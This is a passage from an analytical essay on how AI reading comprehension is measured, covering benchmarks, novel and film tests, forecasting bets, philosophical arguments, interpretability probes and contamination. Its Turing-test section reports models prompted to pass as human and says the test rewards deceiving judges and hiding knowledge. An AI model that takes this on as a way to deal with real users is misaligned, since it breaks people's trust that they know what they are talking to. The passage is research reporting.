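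where a is the share of clear questions that a system gets right. A score of 80 percent implies that a is about 83 percent, and a score of 90 percent implies about 94 percent. The test can easily tell these two systems apart. It can't do the same for scores of 94.5 and 95, which differ by only five questions, because two equally good readers will often differ by that much through luck on the arbitrary ones.

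A system can also outscore people while reading less well. Suppose a careful person correctly answers 98 percent of the 900 clear questions and half of the 100 arbitrary ones, for a total of 882 + 50 = 932. A system trained on thousands of examples labeled by the same workers may have learned how they tend to decide unclear cases. If it gets 95 percent of the clear questions and 80 of the arbitrary ones right, its total is 855 + 80 = 935. It scores three points higher than the person, although it misread 45 clear questions and the person misread only 18.

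The researcher thought that models had probably reached the noise ceiling on SNLI and MultiNLI by 2020, and that SuperGLUE had much the same problem. If so, the dates systems passed these tests show when they became roughly as good as hurried workers at predicting the labels. Predicting labels that well requires some comprehension, but less than "human level" suggests.

### Contrast sets and adversarial questions

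The researcher recommended two better kinds of test. The first is a contrast set, in which someone changes an item slightly, in a way that should change the answer, and checks whether the system's answer changes too. For instance, if the woman with the bamboo sticks is talking to one man instead of two, it no longer follows that at least three people are on the dock. A system that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer both times.

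Winograd schemas come in contrasting pairs, but the usual scoring counts each sentence separately. If systems earned credit only for getting both sentences right, a system that ignores the word that differs between them would drop from 50 percent to zero. A system that gets 90 percent of the sentences right, with independent mistakes, would drop only to 81 percent.

In the second kind of test, which is adversarial, people write questions while watching a model's answers and keep those that the model gets wrong and other people get right. Researchers made ANLI, the test of logical consistency in Finnveden's data, this way. The researcher who replied to Finnveden pointed out that even GPT-3's poor score on ANLI probably overstated its ability, because the questions were chosen to target the mistakes of earlier models rather than GPT-3's own.

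Tedeschi and colleagues warn that tests made by searching for a model's mistakes can overemphasize rare cases and depend on that model's weaknesses. The score can also be misleading, since a model will get zero on a collection of its own mistakes however rare they are. The number of attempts people needed to find each mistake is more useful.

Finnveden agreed that it would take much longer for AI to beat people on every question anyone could think of, but he did not think this mattered much in practice. People and machines work so differently that each will be better at some things more or less at random. By the time machines are better at everything, they will be far better at most things. He also suspected that enough rounds of adversarial writing would produce questions that hardly ever come up. His comparison was with chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but teams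 of people and computers could still beat computers alone. Requiring a computer to be better in every position would have put the date at least 20 years too late. (He added that, for the sake of safety, he would be delighted if people took adversarial testing very seriously.)

Finnveden's answer is convincing if the aim is to predict when machines will be useful. It is less convincing for the extra sentence in SQuAD, because real documents contain many irrelevant sentences that resemble the relevant one. An adversarial test does not measure how often a failure would occur in ordinary reading, which is what matters.

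A fair comparison holds comprehension and planning to the same standard. If we say that a machine comprehends language only when nobody can find a question that fools it, but can plan once it completes typical projects, we will date comprehension too late.

### Plausibility in ambiguous Turkish sentences

One way to avoid the noise ceiling is to use ambiguous sentences and test whether the same clues influence how people and machines interpret them. Karakaş did this with Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from the reporters was very strong." Either the bodyguard or the model could have run away, but a model has more reason than a bodyguard to run from reporters, so most readers will think the model ran.

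Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences. In half, the clause more plausibly described the main noun (the bodyguard's position in the example), and in the other half, the other noun. Separate ratings confirmed which reading was more plausible. Native speakers of Turkish read each sentence and quickly answered a question about who had done the thing described. Karakaş recruited 102 people and analyzed the answers of 86, leaving out those who were unusually fast or slow.

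Karakaş gave each model the sentence followed by two possible continuations, one for each interpretation, rather than a question. The continuation with the higher average log probability per token counted as the model's choice. The three models were a small Turkish version of GPT-2, a Turkish version of a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3-30B. The table shows how often each group or model chose the main noun.

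| | When the main noun was more plausible | When the other noun was more plausible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% |
| DeepSeek, Turkish version | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% |

Plausibility shifted people's choices by 39 percentage points. It had no effect on GPT-2's choices, had little effect on DeepSeek's, and seemed to shift Qwen3's in the wrong direction. Karakaş suggests that a model may encode a good deal of knowledge about the world without reliably using it to choose between two grammatical interpretations.

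The human result is solid, but the evidence about the models is weak. Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only 20 of the sentences, so 70 and 90 percent are seven and nine out of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. A finer comparison of the probabilities also went in the wrong direction and was less likely to be chance (p was about 0.03), but it used the same 20 sentences. The models might also have done better if they had answered the same question as people, since the probability of a continuation depends on its wording as well as its meaning.

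The study's subtitle says that people succeed and large language models do not, a broader claim than the evidence supports. Two of the three models are very small, and Karakaş acknowledges leaving out the strongest systems for Turkish. The study shows that some models with decent scores on general tests may still miss a clue that ordinary readers use without effort. Asking the leading models of 2026 the same questions about the same 40 sentences would help show whether they miss it too.

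## Tests on books, films and conversation

A Winograd schema gives the reader everything they need in one sentence, while a novel spreads it over hundreds of pages, and some of what the reader believes along the way turns out to be wrong. In Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, for example, an expert named Nusis tries to work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens. She fails because the object is actually the cure for a poison, which changes the meaning of the earlier scenes.

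A reader can look back through a finished book, but someone in a conversation has to work out the other person's purpose as they go, and their own replies affect what comes next.

### Finding a sentence and following a plot

Researchers call the simplest test of long reading "needle in a haystack". They insert an unrelated sentence somewhere in a long text and ask the model about it. GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence every time in texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. This is useful, but it is closer to searching than to reading, because the model can answer the question from the inserted sentence alone.

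Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, introduced NoCha, a test of whether models understand plots. They had 23 people write 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels they had read. All but four of the novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. In each pair, one claim is true and the other changes as few words as possible to make it false. In NoCha's pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis cannot work out which type of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can.

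The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. A model that guesses is right about each claim half the time, so its expected score is

½ × ½ = ¼, or 25 percent.

As with Winograd schemas scored in pairs, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

The best model in mid-2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8 percent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent, although an earlier version had found every planted sentence. None of the openly available models did better than guessing.

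GPT-4o's results also show why the scoring rule matters. It judged about 77 percent of the individual claims correctly, but it got both claims right in only 344 of the 617 pairs about books short enough for it to read. It got both wrong in 15 pairs. In the other 258, or 42 percent, it gave the same answer to both claims, so it could not tell two contradictory versions of the story apart.

The human score for NoCha, 97.4 percent, is not quite comparable with GPT-4o's 55.8 percent because it counts individual claims rather than pairs. Other readers of six of the books agreed with the official label on 148 of 152 claims. GPT-4o scored 77 percent on the same measure. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would have got about 95 percent of pairs right.

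For 121 of the pairs, Karpinska and colleagues had readers record how much of the book someone would need to judge the claims. The six commercial models together scored 59.8 percent when a sentence or two was enough, 47.6 percent when it took a longer passage, and 41.6 percent when it took the whole book. So the models did worse when they had to connect distant parts of a book, but they also made many mistakes when they needed only a sentence or two. One likely reason is that a sentence that belongs to the story is harder to find than a planted one.

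Surrounding text can also lower a model's score. Karpinska and colleagues gave models either one short story or the whole collection that contained it, and asked about the same claims. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. Models also scored lower on fantasy and science fiction (38.8 percent) than on historical novels (56.4 percent), perhaps because knowledge of the real world helps less with an invented one.

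A correct answer did not always mean that the model had understood the plot. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. When GPT-4o judged a claim correctly, its explanation still contained an error 22 percent of the time.

### Newer tests on whole novels

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that the best NoCha score by February 2025 was 67.4 percent, from OpenAI's o1-preview. To improve small models, they had a language model summarize 479 older novels chapter by chapter and write pairs of claims from the summaries, then trained the small models on the results. The accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 28 to 76 percent on new claims of this kind, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha.

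Pham and colleagues think this is because readers write claims about details that a chapter summary leaves out. If so, a model can become good at questions based on summaries and still miss much of what a person notices in a novel. This matters because researchers now often use language models to write reading tests on long texts, since paying people to read novels is slow and expensive.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind with 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. A language model wrote the questions from encyclopedia articles about each book and passages from the text. To make sure that models had to read the books, Du and colleagues discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the text. Without the book, no model scored above 11.7 percent on the remaining questions.

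Given the whole book, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 72.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the longest novels, nearly a million tokens each, as on the shortest, while the other models that could read such long books did worse as length increased. After reading a long book, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also often failed to give the final answer in the format Du and colleagues had asked for.

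The researchers also let models search a book repeatedly instead of reading it through. When a book fitted into a model's input, models scored 4.4 points higher on average if they read the whole text than if they searched it. We would expect this if the questions depend on connections that a reader would not know to search for.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.6 percent understates its performance, because only 95 of 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand were fully correct. But there is no human score for comparison, and questions based on encyclopedia articles probably favor major events over the small details that readers wrote about for NoCha. The model dates from June 2025, and the leading companies have since released several stronger ones. The score is therefore better evidence of what AI could already do in 2025 than of its current limits.

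### Marcus's tests and his bet with Brundage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that machines understand less than their makers claim. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, June 2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about artificial general intelligence. Marcus had proposed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. The second, which Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* quotes in full, was to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations. He added that the key would be "going beyond the literal text".

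Marcus turned these ideas into a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Two of the tasks test comprehension:

- Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize the film without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' motivations and how they change.
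- Read new mainstream novels without reading reviews and reliably answer questions about them, going beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people".

The other tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three more are to produce a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage cannot win unless AI does at least one of these three, since there are only seven others, so he could easily lose even if AI understood every film and novel perfectly.

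Two forecasts on Metaculus suggest that people expected comprehension to arrive before several of the other abilities, although the forecasts cover different periods. In an early forecast on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people together gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Forecasters also gave a 99 percent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

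A panel chosen by both men will judge the bet and may take months. Marcus and Brundage's announcement records no ruling on any task so far. The judges will have to decide what "reliably" means, and one study of films shows that this is harder than it sounds.

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) used NoCha's method on 53 full-length films, selected from older ones with few online reviews. Twenty-six people watched the films and wrote 868 pairs of true and false claims about important events. Other viewers then watched each film once, judged the claims from memory and got 84.1 percent of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the subtitles and images sampled from the whole film, got 63.8 percent.

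An ordinary viewer makes a mistake in about one pair out of six. If the judges require near-perfect answers, they will expect more of the machine than most viewers can achieve. But the viewers answered from memory, while Gemini was given the subtitles and still did much worse.

Much of Gemini's difficulty came from the images. It scored 58.9 percent with subtitles alone and 37.9 percent with images alone. For some claims about single scenes, Zaranis and colleagues gave the models images from only the relevant scene instead of the whole film, and most of the models improved. So a model can fail a question about a film because it overlooks a moment it would understand if someone pointed it out. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they received no sound and only a sample of the images. Neither this study nor the tests on novels covers Marcus's requirement that the machine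 know when to laugh.

### Passing for a person

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's test with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In each round, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person.

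The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a message with a period, and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The character doesn't know much and doesn't pretend to.

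This table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human. If they could not tell the difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
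| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. Jones and Bergen call this the first robust evidence of a machine passing the original three-party test, and GPT-4.5 did pass by the test's usual standard.

It is much less clear what this shows about comprehension. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing how well it understood English. A model that replies in five words or fewer also has little opportunity to show whether it has understood something difficult. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and understands nothing, did about as well as GPT-4o. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from AI.

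The judges mostly weren't testing comprehension. They made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reasons they gave most often for their decisions concerned the style of the messages. One of the better clues that a witness was a person was not knowing something that any AI would know. The test therefore measures how well a system can imitate people and deceive a judge, including by hiding what it knows. Five minutes of small talk requires only a little comprehension, though a witness who kept misunderstanding the judge would soon look suspicious.

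Shared background seems to help judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates may have done better than the Prolific participants because they could ask about campus life. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but in its 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This is too few games to show that judges do no better than chance, because judges who could identify the machine in two-thirds of the games where they reached a verdict could still produce a result like this. Still, it is some evidence that AI can imitate human conversation in languages other than English.

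### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a much more demanding Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner chooses.

Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges split five minutes between two witnesses. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and the judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also quotes a requirement that each session include at least three such trials.

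Two hours gives a judge time to tell a long story and ask about it an hour later, explain an unfamiliar game and then play it, or come back to something the candidate said at the beginning. A program posing as a shy teenager who answers in five words would probably not convince anyone for that long. Even so, a computer could understand everything and still fail because it knew too much or never got tired.

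The bet remains open until the end of 2029, and Jones and Bergen's result does not settle it. Forecasters have at different times put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 60 percent on Manifold and 85 percent on Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

Kurzweil did not claim victory when people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, a persona that excused its ignorance, as GPT-4.5's did. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected many more dubious claims before a computer really passed.

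### What a speaker implies

Suppose a woman asks her friend whether he enjoyed Daniel's concert, and he says, "The hall has very comfortable seats." She can work out that he didn't like the music, even though he didn't mention it. If he had enjoyed the concert, he could easily have said so. People often avoid saying unkind things directly, so he most likely praised the seats because he had nothing kind to say about the music.

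If she instead asks, "Should I bring a cushion to Daniel's concert?", the same reply just means that she won't need one. A system that always treats praise for the seats as an insult to the music would get the first question right and the second one wrong, so a good test would include both.

In 2023 Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 interpreted about 86 percent correctly, roughly the same as the average person. These were single exchanges, in which the question already shows what the speaker is responding to.

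Implied meaning was harder for the models in NoCha, where the evidence is spread over a book. One claim describes Clover, a ghost in a Nora Roberts novel, as benevolent. She plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified Clover as helpful but rejected the claim because the text did not explicitly say she was benevolent. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about a publisher who apologizes to a writer. The novel strongly implies that he is apologizing for a bad review, but GPT-4o rejected this explanation because the apology was vague.

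A model that makes such mistakes may have failed to infer what the author implied, or it may have inferred it but not said so because the text doesn't state it. James Strachan and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in 2024, when they compared GPT-4 with nearly two thousand people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on hints and indirect requests, but worse on stories in which someone says something hurtful by accident. It often replied that there wasn't enough information to tell whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, the difficulty largely disappeared.

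NoCha's prompt may encourage the same caution, since it instructs the model to answer "false" if any part of a claim is false based on the text. Asking whether Clover is more likely to be kind or hostile would better test whether the model understood her.

Readers have to notice when a sentence is ambiguous. "She said on Monday she would call" can mean that she spoke on Monday or would call on Monday. In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues asked models to spell out the different meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted only 32 percent of GPT-4's attempts, compared with 90 percent of the versions in the researchers' own collection. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as people at interpreting indirect answers, but much worse at noticing ambiguity. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

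### What other people believe

Understanding a story often requires keeping track of what each character knows. Psychologists test this in children with false-belief stories. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. A child who understands the story will say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

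GPT-3.5 could correctly answer that Sam, who finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", would think it contained chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, so the label should not have misled her, but GPT-3.5 still said that she thought the bag contained chocolate. It gave the same answer when Ullman said that Sam could not read the label. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually go without connecting what Sam believes to what she can see.

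Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, later used a stricter test. Each of his 40 tasks had eight versions of a story, including some in which the character knows the truth, and a model had to answer all 16 questions about them correctly to get credit. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would need to answer about 98 percent of the individual questions correctly to solve that many tasks. GPT-4 was thus much less easily misled by changes in the story than GPT-3.5 had been.

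Films are a harder test because a character's beliefs can change over two hours. In *Deadpool & Wolverine*, Wade promises Logan that a powerful agency can repair Logan's ruined world. Wade later admits he isn't sure, and near the end Logan sees the agency decline to change his past. To explain how Logan's trust in Wade changes, a viewer has to connect scenes up to 83 minutes apart.

This question is one of 6,327 about 94 recent films in *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote the questions from the screenplays, along with a list of claims that a complete answer should contain. The researchers tested only openly available models. With the whole screenplay available, the best model included 51 percent of the required claims. With images and subtitles instead, the best result was 28 percent.

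Another model that read the screenplay scored 0.61 on questions about a character's false belief, 0.31 on what one character thinks another believes, and 0.20 on what one character thinks another believes about a third. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine an answer's completeness and accuracy. The last score is based on only 112 questions, so it could easily be off by 0.07 in either direction.

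These low scores partly reflect what the models left out rather than what they misunderstood. If a complete answer needs two claims and a model correctly states only one, it scores 0.67, although everything it said was true. The best model contradicted only about one in ten of the listed claims. The lists also contain errors, since two people who checked a sample both found that the screenplay supported only 80 percent of the claims. Nobody had ordinary viewers answer the questions, and many people who followed *Deadpool & Wolverine* without difficulty would probably leave out some of the required claims too.

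## Whether passing the tests shows comprehension

A model that follows a film can still score low if it leaves out half of what a complete answer should contain. A model may also pass a test without comprehending what it reads, which matters more for the ordering claim because we could then learn little about C from the date it passed. Some philosophers and linguists think no test can rule this out, since in their view a program, or at least one trained only on text, cannot understand language however well it performs. Other critics accept that a test could show comprehension but doubt that the existing ones do.

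### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions about stories, written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to write in response, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

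The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

Our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese is weak evidence, because nobody can picture the system clearly and we have no experience of anything like it. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, Searle would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token.

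Searle also assumes that the room answers every question correctly, so his argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail any test. The room comprehends Chinese in the sense that matters for the ordering claim, which depends only on what a system can do. Someone could reserve "comprehension" for beings that consciously experience meaning, but then no benchmark could show when AI achieved it. A law firm that wants a machine to read its contracts wouldn't need to know whether it had such experiences.

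### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that does predict failures. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

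The octopus can manage small talk. If the islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can probably reply convincingly with vague praise. But if a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

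Language models now give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. One reason is that they have read what millions of people wrote about bears, weapons and camping, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller could answer that the extra text makes the gap in comprehension harder to detect but doesn't close it.

A better reply is that text contains much of the world's structure. Suppose someone who has never left a windowless room receives a table of walking times between a hundred villages. If two villages are an hour apart and a third is an hour from both, the three form an equilateral triangle. Continuing this way, the person could draw a fairly accurate map of places they have never seen. They could not tell which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image, but seeing where three of the villages are would settle both.

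Bender and Koller are therefore right that text leaves something out, as Manning's example of the shehnai also showed. It doesn't follow that the missing part is large, or that a reader needs it to answer most questions. Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems trained on text alone, and many current systems are trained on other data too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "LLM" to models that process images and tool commands as well as language.

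### Boards, streets and maps inside networks

The villages show only that a learner could recover structure from text. To find out whether networks do, researchers have looked inside them.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on about 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to read the position of the pieces from the first network's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with 26.2 percent when they used an untrained copy of the network. When they altered the activity as if one piece had changed color, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the stored position to predict moves.

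Othello has 64 squares, exact rules, and no hinting or lying, so tracking a game is much simpler than following a novel. A network can also do well with a faulty picture of its world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 percent of the real streets, its accuracy fell to about 67 percent.

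In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Meta's language model Llama 2 represents where places are. They gave it the names of thousands of places and fitted a simple formula that turned the model's internal activity into latitude and longitude. The formula explained about 90 percent of the variation in location for places they had not used in the fitting. A similar formula recovered the dates of historical figures and works of art.

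This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. The result also sounds more precise than it is, because a formula that only identified a town's country would already explain much of the variation worldwide. Gurnee and Tegmark's formula did worse on countries they had left out of the fitting, and much worse on locations within New York City.

### Unspoken words in Claude

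In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more direct test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model uses without saying them. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to say that token immediately or later. When the pattern is strong, the model is ready to say the token, even if it never does.

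One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 prompts like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also checked that the "spider" pattern did not simply contain the number eight. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the computation than swapping the number, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then its number of legs.

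In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. A model can therefore use a fact about a text when continuing it without relying on the representation it needs to answer questions about that fact.

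Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest patterns of this kind at each point in the text, not counting those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before on SQuAD and on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. But it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and answering questions like the one about the spider. So a model can keep its score on a well-known reading test after losing much of what it needs to summarize a text. This fits the earlier finding that systems could do well on SQuAD mostly by matching words.

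The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as approximate. Between 30 and 46 percent of the swaps on the 50 prompts failed. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude without these patterns "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is too strong, because Claude kept much more of its ability to solve school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

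Anthropic also invited outside comments, including *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Two of the commentators are neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work. They see close parallels with the brain but point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another model.

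Searle could accept all of this, since he never denied that a program could have intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. But the swaps count against the suspicion that a model answers "8" only because it has seen a similar sentence before.

### Test questions in the training data

That suspicion is often justified. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorized a share m of the items and gets a share a of the others right, then

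score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorized a fifth of a test and can answer 70 percent of the rest will score 76 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7).

Developers can search their training data for test items. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for sequences of words, usually 13 long, that appeared in both the training data and the test, and compared the model's scores on items with and without this overlap. In most cases the difference was small. This method misses translated or reworded items. It also flags reading questions whose passage comes from Wikipedia, even if the questions were never online.

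Outsiders usually can't see the training data, but they can test for contamination indirectly. In 2023 Yonatan Oren and colleagues compared the probability a model assigns to a test's questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to them in random orders. A model that has never seen the test would rank the published order above all of 99 random ones only 1 time in 100. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in MMLU questions and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57 percent of the time, which would be very hard to do from understanding the question alone.

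A more direct check is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems to match a popular test of school mathematics. The worst-affected models scored roughly ten points lower on the new problems than on the originals, while the leading models scored about the same on both. So contamination had inflated some scores considerably, but it did not explain the best models' high scores.

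Rewording a test can lower scores even when memorization is not the cause. WinoWhat reworded WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles, and every model tested did worse on the new versions. It also found that whether the original puzzles appeared in training data made little difference to the scores. The models had probably learned to rely on particular phrasings, whereas a reader who understands a sentence should seldom be misled by a fair paraphrase of it.

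### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't assume language models misunderstand things in such predictable ways.

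Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if any person whose interpretation matches the correct one on those questions must match it on every example. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, in which case it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other examples wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

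The researchers used definitions as keystones and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had correctly defined by classifying, generating and editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

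The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, would count as 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28 percent of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all three. But Mancoridis and colleagues mention doubling only for classification, so the models probably failed 40 percent of the time on the other two tasks.

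A more serious criticism in the same post is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students often memorize a definition without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores on the tasks.

Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. A model might have to invent a game whose best strategy uses given probabilities, or describe a person who shows two psychological biases but not a third. Many people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is without being able to write one on demand. Classifying examples is a fairer test, although some of the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists could reasonably disagree about which biases the posts show.

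Mancoridis and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that a definition is too weak a keystone. When they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

They also measured consistency, which does not require a human answer key. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. When the paper's doubled scores are halved, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the incoherence was a fault of particular models rather than of language models in general. But reasoning models had no such advantage when they had to write new exam questions, answer them and grade their own answers. DeepSeek-R1's grades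 were wrong or inconsistent 25 percent of the time on this task, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Who deceived whom

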